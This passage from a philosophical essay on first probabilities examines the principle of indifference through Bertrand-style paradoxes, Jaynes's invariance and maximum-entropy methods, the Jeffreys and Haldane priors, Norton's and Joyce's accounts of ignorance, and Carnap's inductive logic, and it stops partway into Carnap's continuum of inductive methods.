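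According to the encyclopedia entry, the circularity may return at a lower level. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence is balanced, and the obvious test is whether the possibilities have equal probabilities given that evidence. This problem does not arise if there is no evidence at all, a situation the entry treats as unlikely outside artificial examples. The baby waiting for its first ball is such an example, so the principle may suit the baby better than it suits adults.

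We can also test for balance without referring to probability. Suppose an observer knows only that one of two urns is on the table and that their labels, A and B, mean nothing. If we exchange the labels everywhere in this description, the description stays the same. So A and B must have the same probability given this information, and since the two probabilities sum to 1, each is 1/2. This argument is hard to fault when there is just one natural way to exchange the possibilities, but it runs into problems when there are several.

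### The cube factory

Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of at most 2 cm. We know nothing else about it. How probable is it that a cube from this factory has a side of at most 1 cm? The ranges from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are equally long and nothing favours either, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But we could also have described the cubes by the area of a face or by their volume:

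| Quantity treated evenly | Whole range | Range with side at most 1 | Probability | Half the cubes have a side above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of side | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 cm |
| Area of face | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 1.41 cm |
| Volume | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 1/8 | 1.59 cm |

A cube has a side of at most 1 cm exactly when its faces have an area of at most 1 cm² and its volume is at most 1 cm³. The three probabilities are therefore for the same event, and at most one of them can be right. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the first systematic collection of such paradoxes in 1889.

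Van Fraassen points out that we abandon the principle of indifference if we reply that the question is incomplete and ask how the factory works. The principle was meant to supply probabilities where information is missing, so if we have to be told which quantity to treat evenly, we no longer need it.

A version of this problem also arises in physics. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If we list the particles separately, there are four arrangements, and giving them equal probabilities puts both particles in the same state half the time. If we list only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and giving those equal probabilities puts both particles in the same state two-thirds of the time. The two lists differ in the same way as equal sequences and equal proportions. Photons behave as though the three arrangements were equally probable. Electrons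 never share a state, so only one arrangement is possible for them. No known particles behave as though the four arrangements were equally probable, although that assumption probably looks the most natural to someone who has never studied physics.

### Is the principle to blame?

The philosopher Roger White has argued that the paradox would arise even if nobody had ever thought of the principle of indifference. Call two propositions evidentially symmetric if the evidence supports neither more than the other. The argument then needs only the judgments of symmetry that we made about the cubes:

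1. "The side is at most 1" is symmetric with "the side is more than 1", because the two ranges of length are equal.
2. "The area is at most 1" is symmetric with "the area is between 1 and 2", because the two ranges of area are equal.
3. "The side is at most 1" and "the area is at most 1" are true of the same cubes, and so are "the side is more than 1" and "the area is between 1 and 4".

Therefore "the area is between 1 and 2" is symmetric with "the area is between 1 and 4".

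The conclusion is absurd. An area between 2 and 4 is a real possibility, so we have more reason to believe that the area is between 1 and 4 than between 1 and 2. Yet the argument does not use credences or any rule about what to believe. White concludes that at least one of our judgments of symmetry was mistaken, and that a principle about what to do when there *is* a symmetry cannot be the source of the error.

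White's argument assumes that if one proposition is symmetric with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is symmetric with the third. Whether this is true depends on what symmetry means. Someone may have no more reason to believe a certain theory about dinosaurs than a certain theory about medieval trade, or the reverse, because the evidence for them is so hard to compare. If a new fossil slightly strengthens the dinosaur theory, they may still be unable to rank the two. The trade theory is then "symmetric" with the dinosaur theory both before and after the discovery, although the dinosaur theory now has more support. In this loose sense of symmetry, the assumption is false and White's argument fails.

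White therefore needs a stricter sense of symmetry, in which the evidence supports both propositions to the same degree. The argument then works and the principle is consistent, but someone who knows nothing about a factory cannot tell whether its lengths or its areas are symmetric in this sense, so the principle no longer derives probabilities from ignorance. Meacham also concludes, in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, that White's defence of indifference fails.

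### Choosing the quantity that explains the others

Some ways of dividing up the possibilities are plainly worse than others. Huemer's example is a playing card in someone's pocket. We could reason that the card is a three, a four or something else, which gives a four a probability of 1/3. A four either is or is not a club, so the four of clubs would then have a probability of 1/6. Hardly anyone would take this answer as seriously as 1/52.

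In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer proposes a rule for telling good divisions from bad ones. We should spread probability evenly over the possibilities that are most basic in the order of explanation. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag in which every marble is red, blue or green, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The colour of the marble explains the state of the lamp, so we should give each colour a probability of 1/3. The probability that the lamp is on is then also 1/3, not the 1/2 we would get by dividing probability evenly between on and off.

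Huemer applies the rule to a continuous case much like the cubes. Sue's 100-mile drive took between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If we spread probability evenly over the possible times, the probability that the drive took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the possible speeds, the probability is 2/3, because the drive took less than an hour and a half if she averaged more than 66.7 miles per hour, and those speeds make up two-thirds of the range. Huemer chooses 2/3 because Sue's speed caused the length of the trip.

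This is a reasonable way to choose, but it relies on knowing what explains what. If Sue had decided when to arrive and adjusted her speed to suit, the planned time would explain her speed. In the cube factory, length is basic if a machine cuts each cube to a set length, but volume is basic if workers pour a measured volume of molten iron into a mould, and we do not know which method the factory uses. Huemer accepts that the rule leaves some cases open, and that people can only apply it to the most basic level they are aware of. When they discover a deeper level, they have to redo their priors.

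For the urn, Huemer treats the chance of drawing black as more basic than any sequence of draws and spreads probability evenly over the possible values of that chance. If the first ball is black, this gives a probability of 2/3 that the second will be too. Huemer's answer to sceptics about induction is based on this rule. The baby could use it before its first datum only if it could know, without any experience, that chances explain sequences.

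### Restating the problem

Jaynes (1968) looked for a solution in the wording of the problem itself. *Prior Probabilities* starts from the requirement, which is hard to reject, that a person with the same prior information in two problems should assign the same prior probabilities in both. The difficulty is recognizing when two problems are the same.

Suppose we know that some quantity s is positive, but have no idea of its scale. Then it should make no difference to us whether someone states the problem in centimetres or in inches. Let f(s) be the density of probability at s, and let a new unit multiply every measurement by a. The same cubes now have sides of as, and the probability that lay between two old values lies in a range a times as wide, so the density there is f(s)/a. But if the problem looks the same in both units, then the density at as must also be f(as). So:

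f(as) = f(s)/a

The only functions that satisfy this for every a are multiples of 1/s. Under this prior, intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally probable, so a side is as likely to be between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4 or between 10 and 20.

Van Fraassen shows that this removes the conflict for some questions about cubes. If a cube's side is between 1 and 3, the probability that it is at most 2 is log 2 / log 3, or 0.631. For the area of a face, the range is 1 to 9 and the limit is 4, so the probability is log 4 / log 9. This is also 0.631, because squaring doubles both logarithms.

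The 1/s prior can't answer the original question as it stands, because the range goes down to zero, where 1/s adds up to infinity. We have to assume a smallest cube to get an answer. If the smallest side is 0.1 cm, the probability of a side of at most 1 cm is 0.77. If it is 0.01 cm, the probability is 0.87, and it approaches 1 as the smallest side shrinks. Jaynes acknowledged that nobody is ever wholly ignorant of scale, since a change from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy would alter any practical problem. He regarded 1/s as a "pre-prior", a starting point to which people should add what they do know. That is sensible advice for a statistician, but the baby doesn't yet know anything it could add.

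Jaynes had more success with one of Bertrand's own puzzles. Someone tosses a long straw onto a floor with a circle on it, and the straw falls across the circle. How probable is it that the part inside is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits in the circle? The answer is 1/2 if all distances between the straw and the centre are equally likely, 1/3 if all the points where it crosses the circumference are equally likely, and 1/4 if the midpoint of the part inside is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, observes that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's exact position. A solution should therefore stay the same if we move the circle slightly, and only 1/2 passes this test. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle until 128 had landed across it, and the lengths closely fitted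 this solution's prediction.

The experiment worked because people cannot aim a straw well enough to favour one position of the circle over another. Jaynes concedes that a precise machine could produce any distribution of lengths, and someone who joined two random points on the circumference would get 1/3. So 1/2 is a good prediction for straws thrown by people, and it relies on the fact that their aim is imprecise.

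For some puzzles, no answer meets all the requirements. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least 5 cc is water. The scale of the ratio of wine to water seems irrelevant, so we might apply the 1/s rule to that ratio, which runs from 1/9 to 9, and get 1/2. But we could equally apply the rule to the amount of water, which gives 0.27, or to the amount of wine, which gives 0.73. Van Fraassen credits this criticism to Peter Milne and considers it fatal to the whole approach. Jaynes admitted he did not know how to handle a similar puzzle, and suggested that the puzzle leaves so many things unspecified that no solution can be independent of all of them.

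### Maximum entropy

The principle of indifference gives no guidance when a person knows something, but not enough to determine a probability. In Jaynes's best-known example, we know only that the average of many throws of a die is 4.5, instead of the usual 3.5. The high numbers must be more probable than the low ones, but infinitely many sets of probabilities have this average.

Jaynes's rule is to choose the set with the greatest entropy. For probabilities p₁ to p₆, this is:

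H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ... + p₆ log p₆)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero if one number is certain, and with natural logarithms it reaches its highest value, 1.792, when each number has a probability of 1/6. So if we know nothing about the average, the rule agrees with the principle of indifference. If the average has to be 4.5, the solution makes each number about 1.449 times as probable as the one below it. The table compares it with two other sets that have the same average:

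| Number | Maximum entropy | Rising in equal steps | Only fours and fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.138 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.614 | 1.595 | 0.693 |

Someone who expected only fours and fives would be ruling out the other four numbers without any evidence against them. The problem with probabilities that rise in equal steps is less obvious. Jaynes answers by counting the sequences of throws that would produce each set of probabilities as frequencies. For 1,000 throws, tens of millions of times as many sequences produce the maximum-entropy frequencies as produce frequencies that rise in equal steps.

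The die may not behave as this result predicts, because some further influence may be at work. Jaynes thought the method was most useful when it failed, since a failure shows that we have left something out. By 1900, physicists knew that a distribution devised by Josiah Willard Gibbs, which in effect maximised entropy, gave the wrong heat capacities for real substances. The missing information was that atoms can have only certain levels of energy, a fact that became part of quantum theory.

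The method is a good way to avoid assuming more than we know, but it has two limitations as a source of first probabilities. It needs a list of possibilities, and the probability of a six would be different if the list were just "six" and "not six". The count of ways also gives equal weight to every sequence, which is the equal sequences prior again. Jaynes derives the independence of separate trials from maximum entropy, arguing that someone with no information about correlations should not assume any. A baby that maximises entropy over sequences of colours will therefore learn nothing from the first ball. To learn from it, the baby would have to apply the method to something else, such as the proportion of black balls, and its ignorance gives it no reason to do so.

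### Three uninformative priors and one black ball

Statisticians often want a prior that adds as little as possible to the data. Let θ be the proportion of black balls in an urn, and suppose the observer replaces each ball after drawing it. Laplace chose the uniform prior, which treats every value of θ evenly and makes the same predictions as equal proportions. But a prior that is uniform over θ is not uniform over θ², just as a prior that is uniform over the lengths of the cubes is not uniform over their areas.

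The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule that avoids this conflict. The rule gives each value of θ a weight proportional to the square root of its Fisher information, which measures how well the planned experiment can distinguish that value from its close neighbours. If we describe the urn by θ² instead of θ, the scale stretches in some places and shrinks in others, but the weights change by exactly the amount needed to compensate. For a fixed number of draws, the Fisher information is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to:

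1/√(θ(1 − θ))

This puts more weight than the uniform prior on urns in which nearly all the balls are the same colour. The prior named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane goes further and leaves out the square root. Its weights add up to infinity, so it is improper.

Jaynes arrived at the Haldane prior by imagining a population whose members have read conflicting newspapers and hold every kind of opinion about the probability of a success. They all then receive the same evidence, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Jaynes calls the population totally confused if this leaves the overall distribution of opinion unchanged. That requires opinions to be spread evenly over the logarithm of the odds, which is equivalent to the Haldane prior.

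For all three priors, the probability that the next ball is black after b black balls in n draws is (b + k)/(n + 2k), where k is 1 for the uniform prior, 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior and 0 for the Haldane prior:

| Draws so far | Uniform | Jeffreys | Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | no value |
| 1 black out of 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 7 black out of 10 | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.700 |
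| 70 black out of 100 | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.700 |

The observer's prior hardly matters after a hundred draws, but after one draw the answers range from 2/3 to 1. The 1 is the value approached as k shrinks to 0, because the Haldane weights still add up to infinity after a single black ball. So these priors, each of which can claim to express ignorance, disagree most about what to infer from the first datum, when the baby has nothing else to rely on.

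Jaynes thought a jump to certainty is sometimes right. If one small sample from a jar of an unknown compound dissolves in water, a chemist will conclude that the rest would dissolve too, and a probability of 2/3 for the next sample seems far too low. But chemists already know that samples of the same compound tend to behave alike. It would be rash to conclude from one black ball that every ball in an urn is black, and the baby does not know whether its situation is more like the urn or the jar.

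Jaynes also noticed that someone who starts with the Haldane prior and sees one success and one failure ends up with the uniform prior. He concluded that the uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, not someone who is completely ignorant, and that the right choice between the two priors "depends on the exact prior information available".

The Jeffreys prior depends on another kind of information, the design of the experiment, because the Fisher information changes with the design. Suppose that one observer plans to draw a single ball, and another plans to keep drawing until a black ball appears. For the second observer, the Fisher information is proportional to 1/(θ²(1 − θ)), so the prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). Both observers draw a black ball on the first attempt. The first observer then gives the next ball a probability of 3/4 of being black,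 while the second gives it 2/3. These probabilities differ only because the observers had different plans, since both saw the same result and its likelihood is θ for each of them.

A statistician can defend this rule as a sensible convention for limiting the prior's influence on a particular experiment. But it makes the prior relative to knowledge, because the observer must know how the experiment will run before choosing a prior. The baby has no plan for its first observation, so the rule gives it no prior.

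### Indifference and chance

Gallow (2023) argues in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* that treating all the possibilities equally conflicts with another plausible rule about first probabilities, David Lewis's rule that credences should match known chances. On this argument, the conflict would remain even if none of these problems arose and everyone agreed on one list of possibilities.

Consider a coin that someone will toss once. Its chance of landing heads is either 0.9 or 0.1. If we combine each chance with each result, there are four possibilities:

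| Possibility | Equal credences | Credences that defer to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads 0.9, lands heads | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Chance of heads 0.9, lands tails | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of heads 0.1, lands heads | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of heads 0.1, lands tails | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Both columns give heads a probability of 1/2, but they differ once the observer learns that the chance of heads is 0.9. An observer who defers to chance then gives heads a probability of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. One who began with equal credences still gives it 1/2, and so treats the chance as irrelevant to what will happen.

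The conflict depends on the assumption that a coin can land tails even though its chance of landing heads is 0.9. Gallow calls this assumption anti-Humean. Humeans, named after the philosopher David Hume, hold that chances only summarise what actually happens. On the simplest such view, the chance of heads is the proportion of tosses that land heads, so a coin tossed once and then destroyed cannot have had a 0.9 chance of landing heads. This view avoids the conflict, but it also implies that a fair coin must land heads exactly half the time, which few people would accept. Gallow notes that David Lewis's later, more sophisticated Humean view allows chances and frequencies to differ in many cases, so the conflict returns.

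Another reply is to apply indifference only to what happens, not to the chances. The observer would then have to give heads and tails 1/2 each, as in the right-hand column. Gallow accepts that this is consistent but sees no good reason for the exception. Pettigrew, for example, has defended equal credences as the cautious choice because they limit how inaccurate a person could be. With equal credences, the squared errors for the four possibilities add up to 0.75 whichever one is true. With credences that defer to chance, they add up to 0.51 if the coin lands the way its chance favours, but 1.31 if it does not. Someone who wants to avoid the worst case should therefore ignore the chances. Gallow asks why, if trusting the chances is worth the risk, it would not also be worth trusting the evidence of the senses, other people's testimony or the uniformity of nature.

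James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson have argued that the Principal Principle, Lewis's rule for deferring to chance, implies a principle of indifference. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) rejects their argument. Gallow shows that giving up exact credences does not help either, since similar conflicts arise for people who only rank possibilities as more or less probable and for those who use ranges of probabilities.

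White's version of the principle survives because it requires equal credences only when the evidence is symmetric, and it does not treat every two possibilities as symmetric. White counts reasons that do not come from experience as evidence, so a person with no empirical evidence might still have a reason to expect a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads to land heads, which would break the symmetry. Gallow finds this consistent but points out that the principle may then add very little. If other requirements of reason already settle how probable each possibility is, telling people to spread credences as evenly as those requirements allow changes nothing. The baby's first probabilities would then come from those other requirements and not from its ignorance.

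## Representing complete ignorance without a single prior

In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) blames puzzles like the cube factory on the assumption that a state of ignorance has to be a probability function. He keeps the principle of indifference, which philosophers usually blame for these puzzles. If he is right, no prior expresses the baby's ignorance, so it is a mistake to look for one.

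### Why ignorance is not a probability

Norton uses an example from Keynes in which all we know about a man is that he comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Nothing favours any of the three, so we should expect each to the same degree. But we could also list the possibilities as France and the British Isles, meaning Ireland or Great Britain. Nothing favours either of these, so we should expect the British Isles to the same degree as France, and therefore to the same degree as Ireland alone. Probabilities don't allow this, because the probability of "Ireland or Great Britain" is the sum of the probabilities of each. It can equal the probability of Ireland only if Great Britain has a probability of zero. The same reasoning applies to every country, so all three would have a probability of zero, but their probabilities have to add up to 1.

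Norton uses another version of the wine and water puzzle to answer the objection that only the list of three deserves equal treatment, because "the British Isles" is plainly a combination and "France" is not. Suppose we know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 0.5 and 2, which means the ratio of water to wine is also between 0.5 and 2. If we divide each range into three equal parts, each part should have a probability of 1/3. A wine-to-water ratio between 0.5 and 1 is one such part, but it is the same as a water-to-wine ratio between 1 and 2, which covers two parts and should have a probability of 2/3. Exchanging the words "wine" and "water" turns either description into the other, so we can have no reason to prefer either.

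Jaynes's 1/s rule treats these two ratios alike and would solve this version, but Norton shows that no rule of this kind works when we are ignorant enough. Suppose we know only that x is between 0 and 1. Then we know just as much about 1 − x and about 1 − √(2x − x²), which is also between 0 and 1 and gives x back if we apply the formula again. So both should have the same probabilities as x. Since x and 1 − x have the same probabilities, x must have a probability of 1/2 of being above 0.5. The other quantity is above 0.134 exactly when x is below 0.5, so x must also have a probability of 1/2 of being above 0.134. The probability that x is between 0.134 and 0.5 is therefore zero. The same argument works for the rest of the range, but no probability function can give every part of it zero.

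A low probability cannot represent a lack of opinion either. Norton's *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* uses an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer, who asks whether anything lives near the star Sirius. We have no idea, but if we give "life" a probability of 0.01, we have to give "no life" 0.99, which is a confident opinion. Giving each 1/2 avoids this, but 1/2 can't represent ignorance in general, since three mutually exclusive possibilities can't all have that probability.

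Norton's replacement for probability follows from two assumptions. First, if we know nothing about a proposition, we have as much reason to believe it as its negation. Norton imagines a sentence on a folded slip of paper. If we heard that the scribe had written the opposite by mistake, our opinion of the sentence would not change. Second, a proposition never has more support than something it entails. Let A, B and C be the man's three possible countries. A entails "A or B", which is the negation of C and so has the same support as C, so A has no more support than C. By the same reasoning, C has no more support than A. Therefore A, C and "A or B" all have the same support.

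In Norton's state of complete ignorance, tautologies are certain, contradictions are certainly false, and every other proposition has the same value, I. This value is not a number, and A, B and "A or B" can all have it. Representing ignorance this way avoids some suspiciously strong conclusions. For example, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that only one possible world is empty, while infinitely many contain something. If we spread probability roughly evenly over these worlds, the probability that nothing exists is zero. Norton calls this argument a fallacy because it derives near-certainty from a lack of information.

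Someone in Norton's state would lose money if they accepted an even bet of 1 on each of the three countries, because they would win one bet and lose two wherever the man is from. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton answers that they should refuse the bets. A more serious drawback is that the baby cannot leave complete ignorance by conditionalizing on a black ball, since I, as Norton describes it, resists Bayesian updating as well as addition.

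### A set of priors instead of one

A less drastic proposal keeps the probability axioms but gives up the single function. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, introduces it with three urns of a hundred marbles each:

| What we know about the urn | Probability of black by indifference |
|---|---|
| Fifty marbles are black and fifty are white | 1/2 |
| All the marbles are black or white | 1/2 |
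| Nothing about the colours | 1/2 if we list "black" and "not black", 1/11 if we list the eleven basic colour words of English |

The philosopher James Joyce accepts 1/2 for the urn with a known mix, but thinks the evidence does not justify any single number for the other two. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga quotes a similar remark by Isaac Levi, that on some evidence a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

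Joyce therefore represents a person's state of opinion by a set of probability functions, called an imprecise credence. The set should contain every function compatible with the person's evidence. For the urn with a known mix, every function in the set gives black a probability of 1/2. For the other urns, the functions together give black every probability from 0 to 1. A person who gets new evidence conditionalizes every function in the set on it. The person is definitely more confident in one proposition than in another only if every function gives the first a higher probability.

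The set of all probability functions resembles Norton's state, since every proposition that could be true or false gets the full range from 0 to 1. Norton accepts that such a range can represent ignorance in place of I, but finds it needlessly complicated to build the range from additive functions when ignorance is not additive.

### Why the full set cannot learn

The two urns from the beginning show the problem in its simplest form. If the prior of urn A is p, its posterior after one black ball is 3p/(1 + 2p). As p goes from 0 to 1, the posterior does too, so a person whose set of priors includes every value of p has the same range after the draw as before. More draws don't narrow the range. After ten black balls drawn with replacement, a prior of one in 59,050 for urn A rises only to 1/2, and smaller priors give every posterior below 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise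 Probabilities* gives a general version of this argument for any two rival hypotheses.

The same thing happens with predictions about an urn of unknown contents. The full set includes the equal sequences prior, which never responds to evidence, and priors on which every black ball makes the next less likely to be black. It would be natural to blame these. But Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, shows that removing them is not enough. Bradley considers only priors that do learn, on which the probability that the next ball is black, after b black balls in n draws, is:

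(γλ + b) / (λ + n)

Here γ is the starting probability of black, and λ is the number of draws that the starting opinion is worth. Equal proportions is the case where γ is 1/2 and λ is 2. The table shows how four of these priors respond if every ball is black:

| γ | λ | After 10 black | After 100 black | After 1,000 black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.136 | 0.525 | 0.914 |
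| 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

The probability that each of these priors gives to black approaches 1 as the run of black balls continues. But λ has no upper limit, so however long the run has been, the set contains priors whose probability has hardly changed, and others whose probability has reached any value we choose. For example, a prior that starts at 0.05 with a λ of 18,000 gives exactly 0.1 after 1,000 black balls. The probabilities for the next ball therefore still range from 0 to 1, as they did before the first draw. In Vallinder's example, a coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times and tails 500 times. The person's credence in heads on the next toss still covers everything between 0 and 1, even though the tosses seem to be excellent evidence that the coin is nearly fair.

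### How far the problem spreads

Vallinder proves that the problem remains even if we exclude priors with extreme starting values and those that rule out some range of biases altogether, an idea Joyce mentioned without endorsing. Suppose we keep only the learning priors that start between 0.1 and 0.9. After 1,000 black balls, some of them are close to 1, but those with a large enough λ are still close to 0.1. The range has widened from 0.1–0.9 to 0.1–1, so the person's opinion has become less precise.

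Vallinder also suggests a set of priors that is supposed to allow learning, in which neither colour starts out more than m times as probable as the other. If m is 9, this is the set of priors that give each colour a starting probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The condition limits the starting probability but not λ, which must be limited for learning to occur.

Joyce accepted that people cannot learn about a coin of wholly unknown bias. Learning requires "prior views about how potential data should alter your beliefs", and Joyce thought someone so ignorant has none. Vallinder argues that Joyce cannot confine this result to unusual coins. Before there is any evidence, the set must contain every probability function compatible with having none. Perhaps we can exclude functions that break David Lewis's rule about chances, but the rule only fixes how probable something is *given* its chance, and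 the baby doesn't know any chances. Knowing that a coin is symmetrical would help only if the baby also knew further facts about the world, such as that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference. So every proposition that could be true or false starts with the full range of probabilities, and keeps it unless the evidence settles whether it is true or reveals its chance.

Vallinder illustrates the result with a friend who loves spicy food and has ordered a very hot curry a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that he will have it tonight seems too low and 0.9 too high, but Joyce's view rules out neither. The view still supports a few comparisons, such as that four heads in a row are more probable than five, but hardly any predictions about the world.

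### Excluding some priors at the start

The usual reply is that nobody should start with the full set. The statistician Peter Walley thought it a trivial model of a trivial state and recommended nearly full sets instead. Susanna Rinard has argued that the full set is never a legitimate state of belief. Bradley thinks it is the right response to complete ignorance, but that people are almost never completely ignorant. For example, someone who knows they are watching repeated draws from one urn already knows something about how the propositions are related, so they can exclude some priors.

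A small restriction on the set of priors can make a great difference. Suppose we again allow learning priors with every starting probability between 0 and 1, but require λ to be at most 2. The probability that the next ball is black then ranges from 0 to 1 before the first draw, from 1/3 to 1 after one black ball, and from 0.98 to 1 after 98 black balls in a row. If fifty of the first hundred balls are black, it ranges from 0.49 to 0.51. A baby with this set of priors would learn from its first datum, although it began with no opinion about the colour of any particular ball.

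But the baby did begin with an opinion about whether the first two balls would match. On these priors, the probability that they will have different colours is never more than 1/3, so before seeing anything the baby is at least 2/3 confident that they will match. In the barrel with ten balls of each colour, the probability of a match is only 9/19. The baby has no evidence that the world is less like this barrel than like an urn full of one colour, but with these priors it reasons as if it had.

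Any other set that can learn must also contain an opinion of this kind. Suppose that observing E raises the lower end of the range for H from 0 to c, without proving H. Then every function in the set gives H a probability of at least c given E, so before the observation every function must have given "E and not H" a probability of at most 1 − c. The set therefore did not assign the full range to "E and not H", which is a proposition about the world. The same reasoning applies if E lowers the upper end of the range.

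A set of priors that gives every proposition about the world the full range of probabilities represents having no opinions, but evidence can never narrow that range for a proposition it does not settle. For evidence to narrow the range in such cases, the set must already limit how probable some proposition about the world is. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a related difficulty for evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should reflect only evidence. The ways of escaping this inertia seem to bring new conflicts with evidentialism.

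### Is there a third option?

The proof assumes that people conditionalize every function in the set, so a different rule might help. Vallinder and the encyclopedia both discuss rules that discard any prior on which the evidence was very improbable. This would remove the stubborn priors in the table. For example, a prior that starts at 0.05 with a λ of 1,000,000 gives a run of ten black balls a probability of about one in ten trillion. But the full set also contains priors that made ten black balls followed by a white one almost certain. These made the evidence almost certain too, so they survive, as do similar priors that give an eleventh black ball any other probability. The rule works only if we have already excluded such priors, which requires an opinion about how the draws are related. Vallinder adds that the rule can give different results when the same evidence arrives in a different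 order, and may discard every prior.

A person could also give the priors weights that change with the evidence, and so come to trust some more than others even if the overall range stays the same. Lassiter defends hierarchical models, which work in roughly this way, and finds that they learn much more plausibly than plain sets do. But these models need weights before the first observation, and those weights already favour some predictions over others. If the person uses them to average the priors, they end up with a single prior again.

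A person could also simply choose a narrower set of priors, which Vallinder regards as one of the more promising options. The evidence would then determine which priors they *may* include, but they would not have to include them all, and how cautious to be would be partly a matter of "epistemic taste". Suppose someone caps λ at 2 only because they want to learn. They have not inferred anything about urns, and may not think they have any evidence that the first two balls will match. They can now learn, but they also hold an opinion, since they are at least 2/3 confident of a match and will reason accordingly.

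The dilemma therefore applies to this person's state, but it does not show how they must have reached it. Someone who adopts an opinion by decision does not rely on the earlier inference that the circularity objection says the baby would need. The drawback is that somebody else could decide on the equal sequences prior and still give the next ball a probability of 1/2 of being black after a thousand black ones. If a decision needs no support, it is hard to say what this second person has done wrong. Vallinder admits that allowing such decisions gives up much of the advantage that imprecise credences were supposed to have over a freely chosen single prior.

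But a decision might have reasons that are not evidence. In *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, Konek proposes choosing a prior that gives every hypothesis an equal chance of being discovered if it is true, which need not mean giving them equal credence. This is a reason to prefer a prior because it helps someone learn, and it doesn't require the prior to express ignorance. But how easily someone can discover a hypothesis depends on what they are going to observe and how the hypothesis bears on it. A scientist planning an experiment usually knows this, whereas the baby has no experiment planned and no list of hypotheses to give equal chances to.

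## Priors fixed by logic or simplicity

Logic might give the baby a first probability even if ignorance cannot. On the logical account, a tautology T should give some degree of support to the hypothesis H, "the first ball is black", just as any other evidence would. This degree, P(H|T), would not depend on experience. Keynes had no general method for calculating such values. Carnap looked for one from 1942 until his death in 1970.

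### Carnap's two measures

Carnap outlined the first version of his system in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). It starts from a very simple formal language, such as one with two names, a and b, and one predicate, F. If a and b name the first two balls and F means "is black", the sentence Fa means that the first ball is black. A state-description specifies which individuals are F, so there are four. A structure-description specifies only how many individuals are F, so there are three (both, one or none).

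We can now give each state-description a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which it is true, and conditional probabilities follow from the usual ratio. Carnap considered two ways of choosing the weights. One gives the same weight to every state-description. The other, which he called m*, gives the same weight to every structure-description and then divides it equally among the state-descriptions that fit it:

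| State-description | How many are F | Equal weight on state-descriptions | m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fa and Fb | Both | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Fa and not Fb | One | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Not Fa and Fb | One | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Not Fa and not Fb | None | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **P(Fb)** | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **P(Fb) given Fa** | | 1/2 | 2/3 |

These are the equal sequences and equal proportions priors again, built from the grammar of a language. With more names, m* favours uniform worlds more strongly. For four balls, "all black" has weight 1/5, while each of the six arrangements of two black and two white has weight 1/30. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap offered this as a replacement for the metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

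Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921) defines probability by counting rows of a truth table, and Carnap thought that Wittgenstein had meant the measure with equal weights. Coates, in *Keynes, Wittgenstein, and Probability in the Tractatus*, quotes a letter from June 1919 in which Wittgenstein told Keynes that his manuscript contained a few lines on probability that "solve the essential question". Carnap rejected the measure because using it would mean deciding "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

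This is a good reason to reject the measure, but it does not come from logic. Carnap did think logic supports one substantial requirement, symmetry. Exchanging names should make no difference to a probability, because two names have the same logical status. In a language with infinitely many names, symmetry ensures that a black ball never makes the next one less likely to be black. But symmetry still allows the black ball to make no difference, and both of Carnap's measures are symmetrical. To get m*, he also had to give equal weight to the structure-descriptions. He admitted that the principle of indifference could not justify this, since structure-descriptions differ conspicuously in their logical features. He concluded that only the consequences of m* could justify choosing it. One consequence is that people who use m* learn from experience, so the choice depends on already thinking they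 should.

### A family of rules

In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap replaced the single measure with a family of rules. Suppose that every individual belongs to exactly one of k kinds. The probability that the next individual is of kind i is:

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

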